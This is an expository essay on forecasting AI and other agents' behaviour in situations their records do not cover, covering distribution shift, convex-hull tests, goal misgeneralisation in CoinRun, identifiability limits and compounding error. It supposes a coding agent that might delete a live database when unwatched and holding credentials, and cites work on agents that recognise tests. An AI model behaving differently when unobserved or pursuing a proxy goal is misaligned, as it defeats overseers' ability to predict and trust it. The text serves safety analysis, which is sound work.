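# Predicting an agent's behaviour in situations its record does not cover

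## What does it mean to predict an agent beyond its record?

Predicting behaviour from a record is an old practice. Someone collects what a person, a firm or a machine has done so far, fits a statistical model to it, and reads off what will probably come next. Lenders do this with borrowers and political scientists with governments. Companies that let AI systems act on their computers now do it too, since they want to know how such a system will behave before they trust it with more. The practice works best when tomorrow looks like the record. The situations missing from the record are harder, and they are often the ones people most want to ask about. (If an accident has already happened fifty times, nobody needs a model to learn that it can happen.)

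Here, an agent is a person or system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. One example is a language model that edits code by running a command, reading the terminal output, and choosing the next command. At step t, the agent's observation is o_t and its action is a_t. Its history, h_t, is everything it has observed and done before choosing a_t. The agent's policy, π, maps its history to an action, possibly with some randomness, and π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. A trajectory is one complete run, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same notation for AI agents, but its policy also takes the user's task as an input.

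The record is the set of trajectories available to the person making the prediction. A behaviour model is fitted to that record and gives a probability for each action in each situation. Such models take very different forms. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) condenses the trajectories of a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security holes, into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Others are neural networks trained to predict the behaviour of the agent's own network.

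Suppose the owner of a coding agent has records of 10,000 completed sessions, each 100 steps long. The agent overwrote a file without asking in 20 of them, but it never deleted a live database (one that a running service depends on). It had credentials for such a database in some sessions and worked unwatched in others, but never both in the same session. A reviewer stopped another 1,000 sessions early, and these aren't a random sample because reviewers step in when something looks wrong. The owner now wants to remove the reviewer and let the agent keep the credentials.

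### Three kinds of gap

That plan involves a distribution shift, meaning that the agent will act in situations that differ from those in the record. How much the shift matters depends on coverage, the degree to which the record contains situations like the one in question.

An agent's record may contain a few cases in which it was about to save a file under a name already in use. If the agent moves to a project where such clashes happen daily, only their frequency is new. An analyst can then reweight the recorded cases, and Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Extrapolate* that rigorous guarantees exist as long as no situation's frequency grows by more than a fixed factor. The difficulty is that the recorded clashes may be too few to support a reliable prediction.

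A session in which the agent has database credentials and no reviewer is a new combination, because the record includes sessions with each condition but none with both. If the agent has never used a payment system, the record does not cover that situation in any respect, and a flexible model's predictions about it can be arbitrarily bad without further knowledge of the domain. Strictly speaking, the unsupervised database session is not covered either if the owner's rules forbade it, because the process that produced the record then had zero probability of including it. Its absence alone would not prove this, since a situation can be missing from 10,000 sessions by chance. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore treat new combinations as a special case of missing support, but they are worth distinguishing because the record contains some information about their parts.

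What we can infer from an agent's record about a new combination of familiar conditions depends on how we assume those conditions combine. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation before 60% of risky file operations when watched, before 30% when unwatched, and before 90% of risky database operations when watched. If being unwatched halves the rate of asking, the agent will ask before 45% of risky database operations when unwatched. If being unwatched lowers the rate by 30 percentage points, it will ask before 60%. Both rules fit the three recorded rates exactly. Netanyahu and colleagues prove an error bound for a family of rules whose simplest member is halving. If the family contains the true rule and the recorded combinations are rich enough, the error on the missing combinations is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the recorded ones. But we have to assume that the agent's rule belongs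 to this family, because the observations that would test this are the missing ones.

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, measured how far accuracy can drop on unfamiliar combinations of rules. They trained a small neural network on Sudoku-like puzzles in 500 "worlds", each with a few extra rules from a pool of 49, and gave it a symbolic description of the rules in force. It solved 98.5% of puzzles on new combinations of familiar rules. Then they split the pool into two groups, never mixed the groups in training, and tested on mixtures. Accuracy fell to 67.6%, hardly better than the 63.1% of a network given no information about the rules. A version that received two solved puzzles instead of a description reached 82.3%. On rules whose components had never occurred together, the network given a description scored 34.6%, against 52.1% for the one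 given no information, so a description that arranged familiar words in an unfamiliar way made performance worse.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) uses the term "compositional support" for the condition that every component appear somewhere in training. The condition is necessary, but the puzzles show that it is far from sufficient. The owner's plan resembles the split pool more than the easy case, because a rule has kept credentials out of unwatched sessions. Training on worlds that mixed the two groups repaired the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the owner would learn more from a modest number of recorded sessions with both features than from another 10,000 of the usual sort.

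Puzzles with one right answer and a network of about a million parameters differ greatly from a language-model agent, though, and evidence from language models themselves is more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) predicted models' decisions from a single inferred number, a degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation when the decision was posed in a new way, came from a new subject area, or both. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The study covered single answers to prompts rather than hundred-step sessions.

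### Coverage depends on the description

All of this assumed that "watched" and "has credentials" are the right features to sort situations by, which we can't determine from the logs. If we describe situations by their full history, nearly every one after the first few steps is new, because two long sessions almost never match word for word. Describing them only as "the agent is about to run a command" makes them all count as the same situation, seen up to a million times. An intermediate description with thirty yes-or-no features still allows over a billion combinations, and a million steps can contain at most one in a thousand of them.

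Lopez-Miguel's finite-state machines depend on such a choice of description. The method first abstracts the raw traces, and the resulting model treats any two situations that the abstraction merges as the same. This is harmless if what the agent does doesn't depend on anything the abstraction discarded. If the abstraction leaves out whether anyone is watching, the unsupervised database session looks well covered, and it is well covered if the agent behaves the same either way. A description is therefore a hypothesis about which features of a situation the agent's policy depends on.

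### The convex-hull test

Political scientists have met the same problem when studying countries. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) wanted a way to tell, before choosing a model, when a what-if question lies too far from the data. Their deliberately absurd example is the effect of a 200-point rise in inflation on a US president's approval. Any regression that gives a forecast for a 2-point rise also gives one for a 200-point rise. The confidence interval is wider for the larger rise, but its calculation still assumes that the model's shape holds that far from the data.

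The reason for worrying about distance is a short inequality. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that agree at some central point x₀ of the data, and suppose that their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. Then at any other point x

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − x₀‖.

Two models that fit an agent's record equally well can differ more in their predictions the further a situation is from that record. They may still agree, because distance only raises the maximum possible difference. But far from the record, there is no evidence to choose between them.

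By King and Zeng's simple criterion, a question is "too far" from the data if it lies outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data. With one feature, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside an elastic band stretched around the points. Answering a question inside the hull is interpolation, and answering one outside it is extrapolation. Computing the hull is infeasible with more than eight or nine features, but the test does not require it. A point x lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of recorded points, with weights w_i ≥ 0 that sum to 1 and satisfy Σ w_i x_i = x. A computer can check in seconds whether such weights exist, using standard linear programming.

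King and Zeng applied the test to data used in a large literature on the effects of democracy. In 5,814 country-years, they switched full democracies to autocracies and autocracies to full democracies. Only 28.4% of these hypothetical cases fell inside the hull, which included Poland as an autocracy in 1990 but not Canada as an autocracy in 1996.

Each of the coding agent's sessions can be scored on two features, with 1 if it has credentials and 0 if not, and 1 if it is unwatched and 0 if watched. The record contains (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the owner asks about (1,1), an unwatched session with credentials. A weighted average of the recorded sessions can equal 1 on the first feature only if all the weight is on (1,0), which makes the second feature 0. So (1,1) is outside the hull. The same argument applies to any number of yes-or-no features, so for them the test is whether the exact combination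 is on record. With numerical features, the hull can include wide gaps between recorded sessions. If past sessions touched either fewer than ten files or more than ten thousand, a session that touches five thousand is inside the hull but unlike anything on record. For such cases King and Zeng supplement the hull with a distance measure, which divides the difference on each feature by that feature's range and averages the results.

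When situations are described by many features, the hull test counts nearly every new one as outside the record. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is smaller. Roughly, then, a million recorded steps are enough to enclose a new one described by up to about 51 features, while a hundred features would need some eleven trillion steps. Real data show a similar pattern. The paper tested standard image collections, using a trained network's 512-dimensional representations of the images. When 10 of those dimensions were kept at random, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions,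 the share was about 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two collections of photographs. Image classifiers still do well on such test images, so a position outside the hull does not by itself mean that a prediction will fail.

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, had already made that complaint. In their simulations, the test indicated a risk of bias where there was none, and did so more often as the number of data points fell relative to the number of features. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the feature space really is as empty as the test indicates. If each of ten features is divided into ten bins, it takes ten billion points to fill every combination of bins. Their critics proposed asking instead whether a new point is possible under an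 assumed population distribution, but under a normal distribution every point is possible, however remote.

King and Zeng seem right that the test measures how far an answer can depend on the model instead of the data. But the practical objection still applies to agent logs. With hundreds of features per step, the test would flag the next routine session as well as the first unsupervised database session, so the owner would learn nothing from either warning. The test is useful on a short list of features that somebody can defend as the ones the agent responds to, but defending that list raises the description problem again.

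### What exactly is the forecast about?

"What will the agent do?" can be a question about the next action, π(a | h). A model that forecasts "no overwrite" at every step is right for 99.998% of the steps in the record, counting one overwrite for each of the 20 sessions, but it is no help to the owner.

A prediction can also be about a rate across many runs. The recorded rate is 20 in 10,000 sessions, or 0.2%. A forecast of a rate can be accurate even if nobody can say which session will go wrong. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) forecast a quantity of this type, the chance that a reasoning model would repeat its answer if run again on the same input. Their trained forecaster, which reads one trajectory, did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text.

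For irreversible harm, the owner cares about the chance that it happens at least once. If sessions are independent and each goes wrong with probability p, that chance over n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.2% per session, it is 18% over a hundred sessions and 86% over a thousand. But sessions may not be independent. If one badly written instruction causes most of the overwrites, they will cluster, and the chance of at least one will be lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

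### Logs only, or the agent itself

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Econometricians mostly work with data they did not generate. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, typically have a simulator and can produce millions of new trajectories from any policy they choose. People who forecast agents are similarly divided between those who must rely on existing data and those who can generate more.

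An observer who has only logs cannot collect data on situations the logs leave out. For this kind of observer, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even unlimited data from one setting can leave the agent's choice in another undetermined. Other observers have the model but no environment to run it in. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) measured the probabilities that 100 language models assigned to the steps in 500 trajectories, which two of the models had generated. These probabilities alone were enough to predict the models' success rates on tasks in other environments. On a function-calling benchmark, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.69 with actual success, compared with 0.48 for a prediction from model size.

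Someone who can run the agent has far more options. They can replay a recorded session up to step 60 and sample the next action a thousand times, which estimates π(a | h) for that history without a behaviour model. Levy and colleagues got their training labels in much the same way, with ten runs per prompt. They can also observe the combination missing from the record, at least in simulation, by building a fake database, giving the agent fake credentials, and leaving nobody watching.

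The main worry is then whether the simulation is accurate. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes one way it fails. A language model simulating the environment usually works from a fixed summary of the environment's state. A realistic state may be too large to fit in a prompt, so the summary can omit details that determine what happens next. Suppose the fake database returns the wrong error message at step 40. The agent reacts to the message, and the remaining sixty steps follow a history that the real database would not have produced. The agent may also notice that the database is fake, and then its behaviour is evidence about how it acts in tests.

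## Why can a complete record leave the next decision open?

When a forecast fails because the record is too short, more sessions of the same kind will fix it, but some forecasts would still fail however many such sessions were added. The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels that varied enough to stop it memorising a route. The agent earned 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

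The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, as competently as before. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment to explain the term.

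On the training levels, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, so a perfect log of those levels fits both goals. It also fits other goals, such as reaching the wall. To test that one, the researchers built a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses the agent's moves.

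Success rates can hide all this. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment. Its trained agent did not seek out the moved coin, yet got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Anyone who controls the training can easily remedy this by varying where the coin appears. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent mostly went for the coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere.

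The number of such levels that training needs varies from game to game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal can fall short on the intended one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, an agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal on every level loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. In experiments with three maze games, standard training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and 1% in the third. Training that searched for the levels where the agent fell furthest short usually needed fewer distinguishing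 levels.

### Identification

If the record contains no distinguishing levels, more data of the same kind cannot settle the question. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the recorded kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. A small sample can give a poor estimate of an identified quantity, but a larger one will improve it. If the quantity is not identified, a larger sample only describes the situations already in the record more precisely.

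For an agent's policy π, this follows from the probability of a trajectory τ,

P(τ) = ∏ p(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · π(a_t | h_t),

where the product runs over the steps and p is the environment's part. Take a second policy, π′, that agrees with π after every history the recording process can produce. Each recorded trajectory then has the same probability under both. By Bayes's rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. Here that ratio is 1 for every session, so after ten million sessions the odds are what they were before the first.

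The coding agent's record has this gap. It fits a policy of never deleting a live database, but it also fits a policy of deleting one whenever the database blocks the agent's task, the agent holds the credentials and nobody is watching. No session combined those three conditions, so the 10,000 logs are equally probable under both policies.

Whatever determines an agent's behaviour in such cases may lie outside the record. Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it preferred colour to shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their own maze agents followed shape more than colour.

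Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach one object, or one object and later another, and then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 different pairings. Training did not constrain these choices, but a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Two agents that have both learned to reach the same object can therefore choose differently from a pair that neither has seen. Brown and Young could predict such preferences with good accuracy, but they used each agent's training history, which an observer with only a log of its behaviour doesn't have.

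### Known goal, unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, and they make several other generous assumptions. Their agent maximises the expected value of an outcome Y, which is scored from 0 to 1 and which the observer can see. The agent forms its expectations with an internal causal model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The model also predicts what would happen if somebody set one of the variables by hand. In the recorded setting, the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding. The observer also knows those effects exactly, as if from unlimited data in which the agent had tried every decision.

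*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent capable of generalising to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. But that result depends on competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent lacks competence, a false model of the environment can account for its policy as well as a true one.

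Even a complete record doesn't show the observer what the agent expects in settings outside it. Many internal models predict the same recorded effects but differ on everything else. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the outcome the agent expects from the first in the new setting minus the outcome it expects from the second. If the smallest gap across all the models that fit the record is above zero, every agent with such a model prefers the first decision, and the observer can rule out the second. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When the agent has just two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

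### Five types of patient

The running example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and a treatment either works (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). The record is drawn from five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure on record | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | fails | works |
| 2 | level 0 | fails | works |
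| 3 | level 0 | works | fails |
| 4 | level 1 | works | works |
| 5 | level 0 | fails | fails |

The observer does not see the types, only how often each blood pressure level and outcome occur together under each treatment. Overall, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the system prefers B. The observer must now predict which treatment the system will choose for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

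Types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the record covers them. They contribute 0.4 to B's success rate and 0.2 to A's. Nobody has seen the other 60%, types 2, 3 and 5, at level 1, so the system's model could predict any outcome for them. If it predicts that all three fail on B and recover on A, B's expected success rate is 0.4 and A's is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so B's rate minus A's is −0.4. If it predicts the opposite, B's rate is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and A's is 0.2, so A's rate minus B's is −0.8. These are the smallest possible differences, and both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that reproduce the record exactly. Under the new drug, one predicts 80% success for B and 20% for A, and the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A.

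These minimums are limits and don't give probabilities. Someone who judged each treatment equally likely to work or fail for each of the three unseen types, independently, would give the system a 66% chance of preferring B, an 11% chance of preferring A and a 23% chance of being indifferent. But those probabilities come from a prior opinion about the system's beliefs, and more data of the recorded kind would never correct that opinion.

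The record can settle the matter if it covers the new condition well enough. Let p be the share of the record in which the condition already held, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates within that share. The smallest gap of B over A is then

p · s_B + p · (1 − s_A) − 1.

In the example, p is 0.4, s_B is 1 and s_A is 0.5, which gives a minimum of 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, as before. If 95% of the recorded patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the minimum would be 0.95 + 0.475 − 1 = 0.425. B would then do better than A by at least that much in every model that fits the record, so the observer could rule out A. With these success rates, the observer can rule out A once p exceeds two-thirds. If the rates differed by only 10 percentage points, p would have to exceed 91%. At p = 0, as in the coding agent's unsupervised database session, the minimum is −1, the lowest possible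 value, and the record is useless for this purpose.

Predictions get harder when the agent looks at something else before it decides, such as whether the patient has headaches. In place of p, the formula then needs a smaller share,

q = P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)),

where z is the new condition and c is what the agent sees. The denominator allows for the possibility that all the uncovered patients would have headaches once their blood pressure changed. Take the 95% record again, and suppose that a tenth of the patients at level 1 have headaches and respond to treatment like the rest. For them q is 0.095 / 0.145, or 0.66, and the smallest gap is about −0.02. The observer can predict what the system will prescribe if it treats everyone alike, but not what it will prescribe for patients with headaches. The theorem holds in both directions. Whenever the smallest gap is not above zero, Bellot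 and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit the record and recommend different decisions.

### Several records, and a change nobody has specified

Records from more than one environment can help predict the decision. Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet. In ordinary practice, half the patients meet both conditions, and among them B works for all and A works for half. The smallest possible gap of B over A is 0.5 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, so both treatments remain possible. Suppose there are also records from a clinic that puts everyone on the diet, where 80% of patients have the right blood pressure and the success rates among them are the same. The smallest possible gap is then 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which rules out A. Bellot and colleagues' theorem uses the best available figure for each decision from any of the environments, so adding an environment never loosens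 the bounds. The theorem requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate in all of them.

For the coding agent, though, collecting more records of the existing kinds would not help. An unwatched session with credentials has probability zero in all of those kinds, so the smallest gap would stay at −1.

So far the agent has known exactly what will change, but often it knows only that something will, for instance because it is moving to another hospital. Suppose it learns that blood pressure will be determined differently there, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. When a drug fixes blood pressure at level 1, patients already at level 1 stay where they are, so their recorded outcomes still apply. An unspecified change might move every patient to the level at which that patient was never observed. The agent may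 expect A always to work at those levels and B always to fail, or the reverse, so the gap between them can be anything from −1 to 1.

Knowing something about the new hospital narrows this range. In the paper's example, the agent and the observer both know that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, compared with 40% in the record. For patients at that level, the paper's formula gives a gap of B over A of at least −0.55, while the gap of A over B could still be −1. The formula does not give the tightest possible bounds, so the agent may be more predictable than these numbers indicate.

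Knowledge of how the world works can help more than extra data. Suppose the agent believes that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. It then expects patients moved to level 1 to respond like those already there, for whom B always works and A works half the time. The gap between B and A is exactly 0.5, so the original record, with its 40% coverage, is enough to determine the decision. Bellot and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that there is no such hidden factor among patients who share some observed characteristic, and they get tighter bounds instead of a single value. The record can't confirm either assumption, because the two models they wrote out violate the stronger one and still fit the data perfectly.

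They also ask what behaviour reveals about an agent's view of its own decisions. One question is whether, by the agent's own model, a person would have fared differently as a member of another group. The possible answers always span a full unit and always include zero, so behaviour can never establish that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair. Beliefs about harm leave more of a trace. On the medical record, the chance that B fails where A would have worked lies between 0 and 0.4. (In general it is at least a − b, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b, where a and b are the overall success rates. The theorem as printed gives the limits for both treatments working, which happen to be the same here.)

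### Weaker assumptions

Real agents will not have perfectly accurate beliefs, even about familiar settings. Bellot and colleagues therefore let the agent's probabilities for recorded events be wrong by up to 0.1. They sample such beliefs at random and find minimum gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for exact beliefs. Random sampling can miss the worst case, and shifting the relevant probabilities by the full 0.1 gives −0.6 and −0.9. With the 95% record, the same error lowers the minimum for B from 0.425 to 0.225, so the observer can still rule out A.

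The agent may also overlook small differences. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than some amount λ, the smallest gap has to exceed λ instead of zero. The 95% prediction still holds for any λ below 0.425.

A proxy goal weakens the prediction more. Suppose the system has come to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees that a patient is well in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment really worked. The minimums in the original example fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With the 95% record, the minimum for B is 0.9 × 0.95 − 1 = −0.145, so A is again a possible choice. Even full agreement about the successes would leave the minimum at −0.05, because this assumption doesn't cover failures. The system might also count every failure of A as a recovery, just as a level without the coin counted as a success under the CoinRun agent's goal. If the system also recognises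 at least 90% of failures as failures, the minimum rises to about 0.28. If nothing connects the proxy to the real outcome, the minimum is −1.

Bellot and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds assume unlimited data and that their causal models have no feedback loops. Both assumptions are a poor fit for a coding agent, whose commands each change what it sees next.

### Agents that do not optimise

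The negative results about maximisers also apply to language-model agents, even though these agents are not perfect maximisers. If maximisers that fit the record might choose either A or B, then agents in general might too, because the maximisers are among them. Dropping the assumption that an agent is a maximiser can widen the set of possible behaviours but cannot narrow it. (Worst-case bounds that assume nothing about goals do exist, but for this reason they are no tighter.) The positive results, however, can fail without that assumption. The 95% record rules out A only for an agent that acts on its expectations, and a careless or perverse agent could prescribe A anyway.

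Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little can be inferred about an agent's preferences from its behaviour without any assumption about its rationality. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Any reward function can fit any policy if it is paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. An agent that wants something and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and plans in a perfectly inverted way, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. Planners that ignore the reward altogether are among the simplest explanations. These explanations all predict the same actions in a familiar environment, but they can predict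 different actions in a new one.

The critic has a better case if the agent is not a maximiser. A system that prescribes B out of habit, whatever the circumstances, is easier to predict than one that reconsiders. Bellot and colleagues note that training an agent never to take certain harmful actions would change what one could predict about it. An observer could also use the orderly preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents. But each of these predictions assumes something about behaviour outside the record. To test that assumption, someone has to put this agent or a similar one in a new situation where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, as moving the coin did. Even that may not be enough if the agent can recognise tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for such an agent, good behaviour in finitely many tests does not identify its underlying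 alignment.

One can also ask a language model about its own behaviour, a kind of evidence that Bellot and colleagues leave out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about themselves with their measured behaviour and found that the statements mostly reflect how AI models behave in general. Frontier models from three companies were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions about that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour.

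## How fast do a behaviour model's errors grow over many steps?

A behaviour model's own mistakes can lead it into situations the record does not cover, even if nobody changes the agent's circumstances. Suppose the owner of the coding agent fits a model that is nearly always right about the next action in ordinary sessions, and uses it to forecast whole sessions. The model picks an action, a simulator returns what the terminal would print, and the model picks again. At step 12 it runs a script the agent would not have run, and the terminal fills with error messages. No recorded session looks like this, so the model's next guess is worse and takes the session even further from the record, a process researchers call compounding error.

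Errors compound only when a model forecasts several steps ahead. A monitor that follows a live session and predicts only the next action receives the true history each time, so a wrong prediction at step 12 does not affect its prediction at step 13.

Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a model to the expert's choice in each situation and then lets the model act. The fitted model is a behaviour model, and the expert is the agent it models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the next-token prediction used to train language models is a special case of behaviour cloning, so the same theorems apply to it.

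### The chance of leaving the agent's path

Let π̂ be the behaviour model of the agent's policy, π. A convenient measure of one-step error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that π and π̂ give to any set of actions after the same history. Let ε_t be the average of this distance at step t, over the histories that the agent itself produces. Total variation distance also works for whole trajectories, where it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent and the model give to any event, such as "the session includes an overwrite". Over a horizon of H steps,

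TV(P_π, P_π̂) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H.

We can prove the bound by running the agent and the model side by side in the same environment. Random draws from any two distributions can be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the distributions. While the two runs have the same history, they also receive the same next observation, so they stay identical until the agent and the model first choose different actions. The probability that this first happens at step t is at most ε_t, and summing ε_t over the steps gives the bound.

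If the error is 0.001 after every history, the probability that the runs have not diverged after 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of a divergence is about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% from adding up the 100 errors.

The bound holds however badly the model predicts after the first disagreement, because two runs can diverge for the first time only once.

### Why cost can grow with the square of the horizon

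Some quantities keep accumulating after the divergence. Suppose each step can incur a loss of up to 1, for instance because the project is broken at that step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation of a bound on the expected total loss over H steps. If the model errs with constant probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it can incur the full loss at all H − t + 1 steps from step t onward. Summed over t, the expected loss is at most εH(H + 1)/2, and it can't exceed H.

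Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic general result. If J is the expected total cost and ε is the average probability that the clone departs from the expert in situations the expert meets, then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + H²ε.

With an error of 0.001 per step and no recovery, the two kinds of growth look like this:

| Horizon | Chance of a divergence | Expected steps spent off the agent's path |
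|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 makes a divergence about ten times as likely, but multiplies the expected number of lost steps by almost ninety.

Such growth does not need a contrived task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Trained with the correct previous item as its input, it errs at rate ε. When it has to use its own previous output instead, its expected number of mistakes over T items is

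T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula fits, for example, the task of reporting whether a switch is on when the switch never moves. A single slip makes every later report wrong until a second slip reverses the error. With ε = 0.001 and 100 reports, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a model that always sees the true previous value.

### From copying an agent to forecasting it

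Someone who trains a clone to do a task can accept a different route from the expert's and welcomes a better result. A forecaster needs to predict the route correctly when the question is about it, and overestimating how well the expert will do is as much an error as underestimating it.

The theorem still applies, because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1. A forecaster can set the cost to 1 at every step where the agent overwrites a file and to 0 elsewhere. J is then the expected number of overwrites, and the theorem limits how far the model can overestimate it. Applying the theorem again with the costs reversed (0 for an overwrite, 1 otherwise) gives the same limit for underestimates.

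*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that copying an agent and forecasting its expected reward are nearly the same problem when the learner knows the environment's rules. Anyone with a good copy can run it and average its reward to estimate the agent's expected reward with the same error. Conversely, a method that estimates the agent's expected reward to within ε for every possible reward function at once can be turned into a copy whose expected reward is at most 2ε below the agent's.

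The theorems compare distributions over runs, so they apply to forecasts of rates and averages, not to forecasts of one particular run.

Forecasting adds a source of error that a clone acting in the real environment does not have, because the forecaster usually has to model the environment too. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) treats the environment as a second agent whose actions are the next observations. In the side-by-side argument, the environment model's one-step errors are added to the behaviour model's. If a simulated terminal is wrong by 0.004 per step and the behaviour model by 0.001, the bound over 100 steps rises from 10% to 50%. Most of that comes from the terminal, so improving the behaviour model would hardly help.

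Xu and colleagues also show that how fast the errors grow depends on how the model is fitted. For behaviour cloning, their bound on the loss of reward grows with the square of the effective horizon, the number of steps that matter when later rewards count for less. Adversarial imitation trains a second network to distinguish the copy's situations and actions from the expert's, and trains the copy to make them hard to tell apart. Its bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, and they find a similar improvement for learned models of the environment. However, the comparison assumes that each method achieves a small error on its own measure, and adversarial training requires running the copy to see which situations it reaches.

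### A 10% margin and a one-in-100,000 event

Suppose the coding agent, in conditions the record does cover, deletes a live database in one session out of 100,000. A model whose trajectory distribution is within 10 percentage points of the agent's could estimate that chance at anywhere from zero to just over 10%. The owner would feel reassured by the lower figure but would stop the project at the upper one.

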